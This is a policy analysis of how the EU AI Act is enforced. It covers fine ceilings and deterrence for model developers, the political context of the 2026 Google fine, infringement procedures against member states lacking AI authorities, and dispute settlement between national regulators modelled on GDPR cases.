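| Most other breaches | €15 million or 3% | The same | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading answers | €7.5 million or 1% | The same | €15 million or 3% |
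| Daily payments until the company complies | Only if national law provides them | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | None |
| Intent or negligence | One factor in the amount | One factor in the amount | Required for any fine |
| Small companies | Lower of the two figures | Lower of the two figures | No special rule |

The ceiling is the higher of the two figures, except for small companies, which get the lower one. (Slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies also get the lower figure, except for banned practices.) The exception doesn't cover fines on model developers, which could matter for small ones. A company with a turnover of €5 million faces a ceiling of €150,000 for most breaches involving an AI system, but €15 million for a breach involving a model. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose a fine equal to three years' revenue, but the text allows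 it.

Articles 99 and 75c also differ in which breaches they cover. Article 99 sets an EU-wide ceiling of 3% for a list of provisions and leaves each country to set its own penalties for the rest, including Article 73 on reporting serious incidents. Article 75c lets the AI Office apply the 3% ceiling to breaches of "any applicable provision", listed or not. So two companies that hide the same kind of incident could face different maximum fines if one built the underlying model itself and the other bought it.

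### Why there are no daily payments for models

Daily payments, which EU law calls periodic penalty payments, make it expensive for a company to keep breaking the rules, whereas a fine punishes it for what it has already done. The AI Office can use them to make the operator of an AI system answer a formal request, admit inspectors, keep a binding commitment or obey an order.

No such power exists for models. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's online edition, lets the Commission impose only fines, although a later sentence explains how to set "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The procedural regulation of July 2026 also mentions these payments several times in its rules on time limits. But neither text authorises the Commission to impose them on a model developer or sets a rate. The references look like remnants of an earlier draft or of another law. A court is very unlikely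 to accept a penalty based on them.

The gap is most serious when a developer refuses outright, for example by denying the AI Office access to its model. The Commission can fine the developer, but must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the developer keeps refusing after the fine, it owes nothing more until the Commission has prepared a second case. The Commission could instead threaten to restrict the model, which may be justified for a flat refusal of access but would be disproportionate for a late document. Legislators could fill the gap by copying the relevant paragraph of Article 75c into Article 101. Until then, the Commission could state in each order when it will open the next fining procedure if the developer has not complied.

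Article 75c limits the payments to "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Taken literally, the second half would allow 5% of a year's turnover every day. The legislators almost certainly meant average daily turnover, as in the EU's other digital laws.

### What a fine of 3% can deter

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so that the maximum fine is €600 million. It could release a model three months early by skipping tests that the Act requires, and would earn an extra €150 million. As with a negligent national authority, the threat deters only if

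chance of punishment × fine > gain from the breach

With the maximum fine, the threat works only if the chance that the developer pays exceeds 150 ÷ 600, or 25%. The AI Office has to notice the skipped tests, pursue the case and win in court. If the chances of these are 60%, 60% and 80%, the combined chance is about 29%, which is just enough to make the threat work, but only if the fine is as high as the law allows.

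Regulators rarely impose the maximum.

| Fine the developer expects | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| €600 million (3% of turnover) | above 25% |
| €300 million (1.5%) | above 50% |
| €200 million (1%) | above 75% |
| €50 million (0.25%) | no chance is high enough |

The last row is realistic. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. Google's parent company had revenue of $403 billion in 2025, according to AP's *EU hits Google with $1 billion fine*. The fine was about 0.25% of that revenue, while the law allows up to 10%. At the same rate, the developer in the example would still make a profit of €100 million, even if it were certain to be punished.

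If the breach concerned an AI system supervised by the AI Office, the developer could face daily payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. With annual turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. If the extra €150 million is spread over three months, the company earns about €1.6 million a day from the breach, so it would do better to stop. At that rate of 5%, the payments would reach the maximum fine after 219 days, whatever the company's size. They start only after a formal decision, so they don't affect profits made before then.

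The calculation leaves out several things that could change the result:

- **Delay.** The Commission fined Google over its Android phone software in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026) records that the company lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026. To a company that discounts future money by 8% a year, €600 million due in eight years is worth about €324 million today, which raises the necessary chance from 25% to 46%. Interest on the unpaid fine would undo part of this.
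- **Growth.** In its competition cases, the Commission uses turnover in the year before its decision. If it does so here, and the developer's revenue doubles while the case is pending, the ceiling doubles too.
- **Other losses.** A public finding that a developer skipped safety tests may cost it customers, and hospitals and banks may be especially quick to leave.
- **Larger gains.** Being first may win a developer customers for years, in which case €150 million is far too low.
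- **The people who decide.** A manager may earn a bonus for an early launch, while the shareholders pay the fine after that manager has left. The Act's fines for model developers fall on the company.
- **Mistakes.** A developer that honestly believes its tests are adequate isn't making this calculation at all, and needs better guidance.

The formula also leaves out harm to the public. A breach that earns €150 million might do no damage or might kill people, and a fine that just cancels the profit would be the same in both cases. To discourage the worse breach more strongly, a regulator has to keep its heaviest fines for it.

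The threat of a fine also depends on the company's size. For a company with $403 billion in revenue, 3% is about $12 billion, so even a small chance of the maximum fine would outweigh a gain of this size. But the maximum under Article 99 is based on the turnover of an "undertaking", which in EU law can mean a whole corporate group, while the maximum under Article 101 is based on the turnover of the provider. A developer owned by a larger company might argue that its parent's revenue does not count. The Commission should settle this in guidance before it has a case.

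The Commission should probably base each fine on an estimate of what the developer gained from the breach, then add the punishment to that. Article 99 lists financial benefits among the factors that affect the amount. Article 101 lists only the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, along with proportionality and any commitments the developer has made. The Commission could still count the profit towards the breach's gravity, but the developer could object more easily.

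### Keeping national fines alike

National authorities are responsible for fining most providers and deployers of AI systems, so uneven fines could undo much of the work on uniform interpretation. Article 99(7) of the Act gives them ten common factors to consider when setting fines. These include the seriousness of the breach, the profit from it, the number of people affected, the company's size, whether the company acted intentionally, whether it reported the breach itself, how far it cooperated and what it did to help those affected.

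Two authorities can consider every factor and still arrive at very different fines, because the Act does not assign weights to the factors. Suppose the application sorter's maker has a turnover of €400 million and fails to keep the records the Act requires. The maximum fine is €15 million, since that is higher than 3% of its turnover (€12 million). One authority considers the breach minor and starts at 5% of the maximum, or €750,000, while another considers it serious and starts at 40%, or €6 million.

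Data protection offers a partial remedy. The European Data Protection Board, the committee of national privacy authorities, adopted guidelines in 2023 that set starting amounts as a share of the legal maximum:

| Seriousness | Starting amount under the data-protection guidelines | For the sorter's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 10% of the maximum | up to €1.5 million |
| Medium | 10 to 20% | €1.5 million to €3 million |
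| High | 20 to 100% | €3 million to €15 million |

Authorities can lower the starting amount for smaller companies, then adjust it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances. If both authorities in the example called the breach medium, their starting amounts could differ by a factor of two at most, instead of eight. But under the guidelines they can still disagree about whether it is medium, and the highest band is very wide. Worked examples would help, and so would the test with identical files, in which each authority could also name the fine it would impose.

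The Act already gives the Commission a basis for such guidance. Article 99(1) requires governments to take the Commission's guidelines into account when they write and apply their penalty rules, and it mentions warnings and other non-monetary measures. The Commission could set out a common scale of penalties, from a warning for a first minor breach to a doubled fine for a third, before the main high-risk duties start in December 2027. It would have to allow for countries where a court imposes the fine, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind judges.

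A company that can predict the fine for a breach may decide to break the rule and pay. The risk is greatest when the starting fine is low and fixed. A published range of fines, with a rule that the final amount must exceed the profit from the breach, would make this much less worthwhile.

Authorities also have to keep fines for the same conduct from accumulating. If all 27 fined the sorter's maker 3% for one design fault, the total would be 81% of its turnover. Under Article 99(7), each authority must consider fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement. This protects the company but favours whichever authority acts first. A lenient country that quickly imposes a token fine could give the company an argument for paying little elsewhere. The authorities would do better to agree on the total before any of them decides.

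Raising penalties step by step works only if authorities can read each other's decisions. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name, the main content and any penalty. The Act does not require national authorities to do the same, though they send annual reports to the Commission. For fines on model developers, Article 101 requires only that the Commission inform the AI Board "as appropriate".

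The Commission sets a better example under the Digital Markets Act. Its published decision on Google Search is 153 pages long and examines nine Google services, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. Other authorities can learn from it why the penalty was €460 million, and companies can see which conduct to avoid. The AI Office could voluntarily publish its decisions on AI models, with security details removed.

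### The Google fine and the American response

The leading frontier developers are mostly American, and the European Commission, which would fine them, also negotiates trade with the United States. It was in the same position when it penalised Google in July 2026. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two fines on 23 July: €460 million for ranking Google's own services above those of rivals in search results, and €430 million for restricting how app developers direct customers to offers outside Google's app store. Google had 60 days to comply. After that, it risked periodic payments, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

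The US Trade Representative responded that day, speaking of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters under the trade deal with the EU, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). On 24 July Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports. He threatened that unless the EU reversed its penalties, he would use Section 301, a provision of American trade law that lets the government impose tariffs in response to practices it considers unfair.

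Action came more slowly. In early August the Trade Representative's office had still not opened a formal investigation, though an official said it would do so soon, according to iPress's *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози*, a Ukrainian account of an analysis by Politico. In mid-October a Washington group called Public Policy Solutions started a six-figure advertising campaign urging Trump to follow through. The group also wanted federal agencies to review their contracts with European companies, according to RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on a conservative site that supports the campaign. This suggests that the threatened tariffs had not arrived by then. (The United States did impose new duties of at least 10% that July, but on about 60 countries.)

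### Whether political pressure weakens enforcement

Those who think it does can point to the amount and the timing. The €890 million fine was among the smallest the EU has imposed on Google, as Mint notes. In September 2025 the EU had fined the company €2.95 billion for abuses in online advertising. The Digital Markets Act asks the Commission to try to finish such cases within 12 months. The Commission opened cases against Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, but Google only 15 months later, after the EU had completed its side of the trade deal in June 2026. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described the EU's strategy towards Trump as winning time through dialogue. A developer could reasonably expect similar patience in an AI case.

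One argument for the opposite view is that the Commission fined Google again ten months after its September 2025 fine, even though Trump had responded to that fine by threatening tariffs. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called it the EU's "duty to defend rule of law", according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026). The low amount also has ordinary explanations. Ziady (2026), in *Europe fines Google $1 billion for ‘harming’ rivals*, reports that the Commission considered the gravity and duration of the breaches, and that Google had already begun to test and introduce some changes. Negotiations over those changes may also explain part of the delay. According to Politico's analysis, the EU was less vulnerable than a year earlier, partly because the US Supreme Court had struck down Trump's largest tariffs.

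The case shows that American pressure does not stop the Commission from imposing fines. It is much harder to tell whether the pressure delays or reduces them, because nobody can observe the fine that the Commission would have chosen without the threats. The 15 extra months are the most suspicious detail, but that delay could also have happened without the pressure.

Pressure could have more effect in AI cases. Google's fine followed years of practice in competition law, while the AI Office's first decision would test a new law. An order to withdraw an American company's best model would also cause a much larger dispute than a fine of 0.25% of turnover. If the Commission hesitates to take the top steps for this reason, companies will have less reason to comply at the lower ones too, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict. In an open letter described by Soares, organisations similarly wrote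 that the regime's credibility "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances".

A published method for setting fines would make a political discount visible. If the starting amount for a serious breach is at least 20% of the maximum and the Commission imposes 2%, it has to explain the difference. The first cases could be against developers that have still not published a summary of their training data, because they are breaking a clear duty and the dispute about testing does not affect them. If the Commission fined several of them on the same day by the same formula, including any European or Chinese ones, it would be harder for Washington to call the fines discrimination. The fines could be modest, since their purpose would be to show other developers that a warning can lead to a fine.

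## Acting against a government that does not apply the rules

The AI Office cannot fine a national authority or give it orders, so the European Commission has to act against the state as a whole, even when the fault lies with one ministry, a deadlocked parliament or an independent agency. The department that includes the AI Office would prepare the case, the Commission would decide whether to bring it, and only the Court of Justice could impose a fine.

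### From a letter to a fine

The Commission normally starts informally. Roberto Viola, the head of the department that includes the AI Office, wrote to governments asking them to list their AI authorities and each one's responsibilities. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warned that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against any state that missed the August 2025 deadline. If reminders fail, the Commission can hold a structured dialogue, known as EU Pilot, with the government or go straight to the formal stages.

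| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue (optional) | The Commission asks questions, and the government has 10 weeks to answer | Target 9 months; average 28 months in 2023 |
| Letter of formal notice | The Commission describes the suspected breach, and the government has two months to reply | Target 3 years from this letter to court or closure; average 3.3 years in 2023 |
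| Reasoned opinion | The Commission sets out the breach in full, with a last deadline for ending it | Included in the 3 years |
| First court case | The Court decides whether the state broke EU law, but imposes no fine | Roughly 2 years |
| Second letter and referral | If the state ignores the judgment, the Commission goes back to the Court | Target 18 months; average 43 months in 2023 |
| Second court case | The Court can impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both | Roughly 2 years |

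The times for the two court cases are rough estimates. The other figures come from the European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024), a review of how the Commission handled cases from 2012 to 2023. A clean-up of old files raised some of the 2023 averages, but the Commission still caused much of the delay in the informal stage. In 2023, governments answered within about nine weeks, and Commission officials then took an average of 64 weeks to assess the answers. Of the 15 departments the auditors compared, Viola's had the slowest dialogues, at 23 months.

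The Commission cannot use the faster route to a fine in AI cases. Article 260(3) of the EU treaty lets it ask for a fine the first time it goes to court, but only when a state has failed to notify the national laws that put a directive into effect. The AI Act is a regulation, which applies without such laws, so the Commission needs two judgments to get a fine, under Article 260(2). The same distinction limits the reforms in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026). Its promise to issue most reasoned opinions within six months applies only when states are late in putting directives into effect. For regulations, the Commission promises fewer deadline extensions and a new IT tool that governments will use to notify it of their authorities.

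If the Commission sent a letter in January 2027 and kept to its own targets, the first fine would come in about mid-2035 (3 + 2 + 1.5 + 2 years). Even if the case reached the Court in one year instead of three, the fine would not come until 2033, more than five years after the main high-risk duties start in December 2027.

The Court can move much faster when it orders interim measures. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for ignoring interim measures on a disciplinary chamber for judges. But the Commission would have to show that serious and irreparable damage was likely to occur before the judgment, which is hard when the complaint is that a government has not set up an office. It might succeed if a dangerous product were on sale and nobody in the country had the power to remove it.

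### What the fine would be

The Commission proposes an amount and the Court decides. The European Commission's *Annual update of data used for calculation of financial sanctions* (2026) sets the current rates, which give these formulas:

daily penalty = €3,560 × seriousness × duration × country factor

lump sum = €1,190 × seriousness × country factor × days of continued breach

Under the Commission's 2023 rules on these sanctions, the seriousness factor ranges from 1 to 20. The duration factor is 0.1 for each month since the first judgment, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 3. The country factor depends only on GDP, because the Commission changed its method after a 2024 judgment in a case against Poland. It ranges from 0.03 for Malta to 6.49 for Germany.

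Of the six states that had no AI authority in November 2026, Belgium has the largest economy and Croatia the smallest. In the table below, the Commission rates the seriousness of the breach at 10 and returns to the Court 20 months after the first judgment, which gives a duration coefficient of 2. The second judgment comes 1,000 days after the first.

| | Belgium | Croatia |
|---|---|---|
| Country factor | 0.93 | 0.13 |
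| Daily penalty | €66,216 | €9,256 |
| Daily penalty over a year | €24.2 million | €3.4 million |
| Lump sum for 1,000 days | €11.1 million | €1.5 million |
| Minimum lump sum | €3.1 million | €0.4 million |

An authority with 20 staff might cost €2 million a year, so once the daily penalty was running, either country would save money by setting one up. Until then, waiting could cost less. If Croatia waited six and a half years and appointed its authority just before the second judgment, it would save €13 million and owe a lump sum of about €1.5 million. Belgium would roughly break even. I doubt that any government is delaying to save €2 million a year, but under the formula a small state has little financial reason to hurry.

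The Court can impose penalties far larger than the formula gives. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million a day for disobeying a judgment on asylum. At current rates, the formula's maximum for Hungary is about €66,000 a day. In April 2026 the Commission said it would calculate penalties more strictly and propose higher amounts. A state cannot easily refuse to pay, because the Commission can deduct the money from EU funds owed to that state, as it did with Poland.

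### What the success rates can show

The Commission says governments settle two thirds of cases after the first letter and about 95% before any referral to the Court. DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits* gives the same 95% for the more than 1,000 cases closed in 2023. In 2025 the Commission opened 552 cases, closed 554 and referred 71 to the Court, 20 of them with a request for fines, according to Eunews (2026).

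The auditors' figures for 2012 to 2023 separate two kinds of case. Most letters go out automatically when a state misses the deadline for a directive. The rest follow an investigation or a complaint, and a case about an AI authority would be of this second kind.

| Stage at which the case closed | Automatic cases | Investigations and complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of formal notice | 77% | 66% |
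| Reasoned opinion | 21% | 27% |
| Referral to the Court, before judgment | 2% | 3% |
| First judgment or later | 0.2% | 4% |
| *Share of all opened cases still open at the end of 2023* | *8%* | *30%* |

About 7.5% of the closed cases in the second group went to court, roughly four times the share in the first. Even this figure makes the procedure look better than it is, because 30% of the group's cases were still open, and those are probably harder than the ones the Commission had closed.

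The 66% can include cases that would have closed without a threat, so it is not the success rate of a threat. Suppose there are 100 governments that are late in naming an authority. Seventy have a bill in parliament that will pass within a year whatever the Commission does, and 30 are resisting. The Commission writes to all 100, and the letter persuades five of the 30. Seventy-five cases then close at the first stage, but only five of them because of the letter. The later stages will look weak by comparison because they deal only with the 25 most stubborn governments.

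The figures are also biased in the other direction, since they omit governments that act on time because they expect a letter. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing similar governments that got the letter at different times. If the Commission has to write to a dozen late states in two batches anyway, it could produce this evidence with little extra work by choosing the first batch by lot and checking whether those states finish sooner.

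Fines have a mixed record. From the creation of the power in the 1990s to the end of 2023, the Court imposed them in 47 cases. In 31 of these the state complied, on average 1.3 years later. In the other 16 the states were still in breach after paying a total of €1.4 billion, and in six of those cases they had been paying for more than eight years. The Commission explains that many of these breaches take years of building work to fix. That explanation would not excuse a government without an AI authority, because setting one up requires a law and some staff but no construction.

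### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Digital Services Act placed much the same duties on governments as the AI Act does. Each had to name a national coordinator, give it powers and adopt rules on penalties by 17 February 2024, according to CDE Almería's *The Commission takes five countries to the CJEU*. Only 67 days after that deadline, the European Commission's *Commission calls on Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Poland, Portugal and Slovakia to designate* (2024) announced letters to those six states.

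On 7 May 2025 the Commission decided to take Czechia, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal and Spain to court (Kroet 2025, *European Commission sues five countries for not applying digital platform rules*). *EU refers Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland, Portugal to court* reports that Poland had no empowered coordinator, that the other four had each named one without giving it the powers it needed, and that none of the five had adopted rules on penalties. So a government cannot end a case merely by naming an agency.

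Estonia and Slovakia had dropped out of the proceedings by then, so two of the first six states avoided court. That is far below the usual 95%, although six states are too few to prove anything. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes five Member States to CJEU* called the five the last offenders, but MLex's *Five EU countries referred to top court for digital rulebook enforcement failure* (2025) reports that Bulgaria received a reasoned opinion the same day.

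A Czech ministry spokesman, quoted in European Newsroom's *Brussels sues five EU countries including the Czech Republic*, played down the referral, noting that the Commission had not yet filed the lawsuit and that his country faced no fine for the time being. He was right, because this law is also a regulation, so a fine requires two judgments. In Poland the government got a bill through parliament, but President Karol Nawrocki vetoed it in January 2026, eight months after the referral, because he objected to the powers it gave officials over online content. By then the Polish government wanted to comply but could not, and neither letters nor fines are aimed at the president, who was blocking the law.

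### No known case over AI authorities

By early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline, no infringement procedure over a missing AI authority was publicly known. The Commission announces only its main decisions each month, but others can be checked in its online register. Sergey Lagodinsky's request for formal proceedings, which Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported on 9 November, does not oblige the Commission to act. The Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that the Commission may choose which cases to bring, and private parties cannot sue it for declining one.

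The Commission's timing in comparable cases has varied widely. On 19 November, it sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not named authorities under the EU's deforestation law or had not notified the Commission of them, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). The deadline had passed nearly three years earlier, but legislators had since postponed the law's main duties twice. The Commission may wait until an authority has work to do before sending letters. If so, governments might not hear from it about AI until late 2027.

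That would be too late, because the bans and the transparency duties already apply and a new authority needs months to recruit. Several of the latecomers have also been late before. Agence Europe reported that Austria, Belgium and Slovakia were among 18 states that received letters for not naming an authority under the Data Governance Act, a law on data sharing. Slovakia and Bulgaria were also late with their platform coordinators. Another friendly reminder seems unlikely to change this, whereas a letter of formal notice takes the Commission little effort and at least starts the infringement procedure.

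There is a case for patience with the ten states that had already made a provisional choice, since suing them over a missing signature would waste officials' time. It would be reasonable to give them a fixed deadline and write to the six states that had not made even a provisional choice.

### Why a passive authority is harder to reach

It is easy to prove that a government has not set up an authority, because a law in force either names a body and gives it powers or does not. Proving that an existing authority is failing to apply the rules is harder, since it has a statute and an office, and its government can answer that the agency is independent and sets its own priorities.

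A government cannot use its regulator's independence as a legal defence, because a state answers for all its public bodies. But the Commission has to prove the breach, which is difficult because it cannot rely on presumptions. One neglected complaint about the application sorter would show very little. In a 2005 judgment on illegal waste dumping in Ireland, a case the Commission had built on 12 complaints, the Court accepted that a series of individual cases could prove a general and persistent failure by the authorities. For AI, the Commission would need something similar, such as a dozen files that one authority left untouched for a year while other authorities acted on the same products. File-level records and tests with identical cases would give the Commission much better evidence than it has now.

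Even if the Commission wins in court, little might change. The Court can declare that a state failed to supervise AI systems properly, but it will not run the state's agency. The government could hire three inspectors, open the 12 files and report that it had complied. The Commission would then have to decide whether to start again. Börzel's and Tallberg's work suggests that the Commission should first ask whether the agency lacks capacity or will, because a judgment does not give an agency trained staff.

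The procedure also leaves outsiders with little information. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about long-running cases and the limited information it publishes on each, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman asks Commission about delays in its handling of infringement complaints*. A job applicant whose complaint brought no result may never learn whether it contributed to a case.

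### Withheld funds, scoreboards and private lawsuits

**Withholding funds** can hurt a government much more than a fine, but it also lets both sides bargain over the money. The Commission withheld about €10.2 billion from Hungary until the country passed laws to make its judges more independent, and released the money in December 2023. The release came a day before a summit at which Hungary could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine, and the European Parliament sued the Commission, arguing that the reforms were inadequate.

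The EU's general rule for protecting its budget would not cover a missing AI authority, because it applies only to breaches of the rule of law that threaten the EU's finances. The next long-term budget, due to start in 2028, may allow the EU to tie funding to AI supervision, because the European Commission says it will pay particular attention to whether states respect EU law when it funds their national plans. A modest condition would be enough, such as making a tenth of a country's digital funding depend on having an authority with working testers. Unlike a lawsuit, this condition could also apply to a passive authority, because the Commission could define in advance what "working" means. The condition should not affect money for hospitals or farmers, who have no influence over AI supervision.

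**Scoreboards** cost very little. The Commission has published one for the single market since 1997, ranking governments partly by how many directives they have failed to put into national law. The average backlog fell from 6.3% of directives in 1997 to about 1% in 2008, but the Commission was also bringing infringement cases throughout that period, so nobody can say how much the ranking contributed. Ministers dislike coming last, but they can improve their score by passing a law without applying it.

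An AI scoreboard should therefore show when each authority received its powers, how many people it has who can test a product, and the age of its oldest unresolved complaint. It should also show how long the Commission has had each government's reply without acting on it. The auditors found that the Commission does not publish how well it meets its own targets, and governments will take criticism for lateness more seriously from an institution that reports its own delays.

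**Private lawsuits** can go ahead even if the Commission is unwilling to act. *Putting the citizen at the centre of EU enforcement*, a 2025 study for the European Parliament, treats them as a separate route from the infringement procedure, with their own barriers. Since the *Francovich* judgment of 1991, people have been able to claim damages from a state that breaks EU law if the rule was meant to give them rights and the breach was serious enough and directly caused their loss.

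A rejected job applicant in a country without an AI authority would struggle to meet the first and last of these conditions. She would have to show that the duty to appoint an authority exists for her benefit, and that an authority would have stopped the AI system that sorted applications in time. Air-quality law suggests she might do better to seek an order that the government act than to seek damages. The Court ruled in 2008 that residents could make authorities draw up a plan against pollution, but in 2022 it ruled that they could not claim damages under the same body of law.

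The AI Act gives everyone the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. EU data-protection law also lets people go to court if the authority ignores their complaint for three months, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Whether someone can sue an AI authority for ignoring a complaint therefore depends largely on national procedure, so this remedy is uneven across the EU. Legislators could add the right to sue in one sentence, and it would help most against passive authorities, where the infringement procedure is weakest. Well-funded companies would use the right too, probably to demand action against their rivals, and an authority with three inspectors could end up spending its time on the complaints of whoever sued first.

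## Settling disputes between authorities and taking over their cases

A court case against a government takes years, which is too long when two authorities disagree about one product. Suppose the Danish authority orders the application sorter off the market, and the authority in the Netherlands, where the sorter's maker is based, thinks the Danes have misread the law. Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act require the Commission to settle such a dispute within six months.

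### How the AI Act settles a dispute

A national authority can act against any AI system under its supervision that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the company behind it is based in another country. The hypothetical case below is set after the duties for hiring tools have taken effect.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The Danish authority finds that the sorter breaks the Act. It gives the maker 15 working days, the longest period allowed, to correct it. Because the maker sells the sorter in other countries too, the authority also informs the Commission and the other member states. |
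| 1 February 2028 | The fault remains, so Denmark provisionally bans the sorter and notifies the Commission and the other member states of the ban. |
| 20 April 2028 | The Dutch authority objects, arguing that a recruiter confirmed every rejection. |
| 1 May 2028 | The three months for objections end. |
| 1 August 2028 | The Commission must have decided by now, after consulting the Danish authority and the maker. |

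If the Commission finds the ban justified, every member state must also restrict the sorter, for example by ordering it off the national market. If not, Denmark must lift the ban. Disputes about prohibited AI practices move faster. Objections are due within 30 days of the notification, and the Commission's decision is due within 60 days of it.

The Commission can also challenge a ban when no national authority objects. The maker can't trigger the procedure, but it has a right to be heard and can go to court. If the maker claims that its tool poses too little risk to count as high-risk, the authority first tests that claim under Article 80. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission described this step to governments as a deterrent, because authorities can override the exemption and fine a company that used it to avoid the rules.

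If nobody objects by 1 May, the Danish ban counts as justified and the other countries must act on it. An authority with no time to read the Danish file therefore ends up following the ban anyway. One careful investigation can thus protect people in 27 countries, which reduces the damage from free-riding, but a badly reasoned ban could spread the same way. The AI Office should read every notification itself, because the authorities least able to spot a mistake are also the least likely to object.

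The procedure covers bans, restrictions, withdrawals and recalls, but not fines. If Denmark fined the maker €6 million and the Netherlands fined it €750,000 for the same fault, nobody could ask the Commission to decide between them. Nobody can use the procedure against an authority that has done nothing either, although another authority may still act in its own market.

### Ireland and the home-authority rule

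The Commission had not announced any decision under Article 81 by early December 2026, so the best evidence on disputes between authorities comes from data protection. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, when a company's conduct affects several countries, the authority in the country where it has its European headquarters leads the investigation. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so many of the largest cases go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

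The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides the disputed points, normally by a two-thirds majority. The DPC must then adopt a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

Critics have accused the DPC of being slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98% of the major EU cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved. In 2023 it said that other authorities had overruled the DPC in three quarters of its decisions in such cases. The European Parliament asked the Commission in 2021 to open infringement proceedings against Ireland, but the Commission did not.

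The DPC rejected this account. Helen Dixon, who led it until 2024, argued that critics ignored the complaints it had resolved, and that inquiries into large companies need time because they have to withstand legal challenge. In 2022 the DPC published figures showing it had concluded about two thirds of the cross-border complaints for which it was the home authority.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the campaign group counted decisions in major cases while the DPC counted individual complaints, many of which end in a settlement between the company and the complainant. An authority can resolve many complaints while its most important cases stay open for years. After an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission agreed in 2023 to collect regular overviews of large cross-border investigations from all national data-protection authorities. The AI Office could ask for similar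 overviews from the start.

### The WhatsApp fine

The DPC opened an inquiry in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp had told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft decision with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. The DPC could not reach agreement with them, so it referred the dispute to the Board on 3 June 2021.

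The Board ruled on 28 July. It found additional infringements and cut the time WhatsApp had to correct its practices from six months to three. It also held that the DPC should consider the turnover of the whole corporate group when setting the fine, and should count every infringement instead of only the gravest. The Board told the DPC to reassess the fine but did not name a figure. On 2 September the DPC announced a fine of €225 million, between 4.5 and 7.5 times what it had first proposed.

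The Board settled the dispute in 55 days, but the procedure did nothing to shorten the two years that the inquiry had taken to produce a draft. The procedure corrected a larger difference in a later case, in which the DPC proposed to stop Meta's transfers of Facebook users' data to the United States without fining the company. The Board told the DPC to add a fine, which the DPC set at €1.2 billion in May 2023.

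These cases show that the same facts can lead to very different penalties when one authority decides alone. They don't prove that the DPC favoured local companies. It may have sincerely read the rules on fines differently, and the other authorities may have found it easy to demand large fines when they faced none of the political consequences.

### What the courts added

WhatsApp challenged the Board's ruling at the EU's General Court, which declared the action inadmissible in December 2022 because the company could contest the DPC's final decision in Ireland. In February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that WhatsApp could sue the Board and sent the case back. More than four years after the fine, the EU courts had yet to decide whether the Board's ruling was correct.

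When a central AI regulator rules on a dispute between national authorities, its ruling can be challenged in a second lawsuit, separate from the one against the national decision. The AI Office should therefore keep a full record of its reasons, even when it only tells a national authority to reconsider its decision.

The DPC also went to court over the Board's December 2022 instruction to investigate further how Meta's services handled sensitive data. It argued that the Board had no power to direct an independent authority's inquiries, but the General Court rejected this argument in January 2025. The Board can therefore require a broader investigation as well as a stricter decision. Article 81 gives the Commission no similar power over national AI authorities.

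EU legislators addressed the delays in Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will apply from April 2027. It gives a home authority 15 months to produce a draft decision in an ordinary case, up to 27 in a complex one, and 12 under a simplified procedure. The home authority must also share its view of the main issues early, so that disagreements can surface before it has spent two years on a draft. The WhatsApp inquiry took just over 24 months to produce a draft, so it would have missed the ordinary deadline but met the extended one. If authorities treat every case against a large company as complex, the new deadlines may change little.

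AI products under national supervision are less likely to get stuck in this way, because one country's authority does not have to wait for another's. In data protection, by contrast, authorities other than the lead one can usually act alone only in urgent cases, and for no more than three months. Norway did so in July 2023, when it temporarily banned Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising without a valid legal basis. In October the Board ordered the DPC to extend the ban across the European Economic Area.

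### Taking a case away from an authority

Dispute settlement leaves the case with the national authority, while a takeover moves it to the central regulator. A takeover makes sense only as a last step, when the national authority has had clear guidance, an offer of help and a deadline, and still has not dealt with the case.

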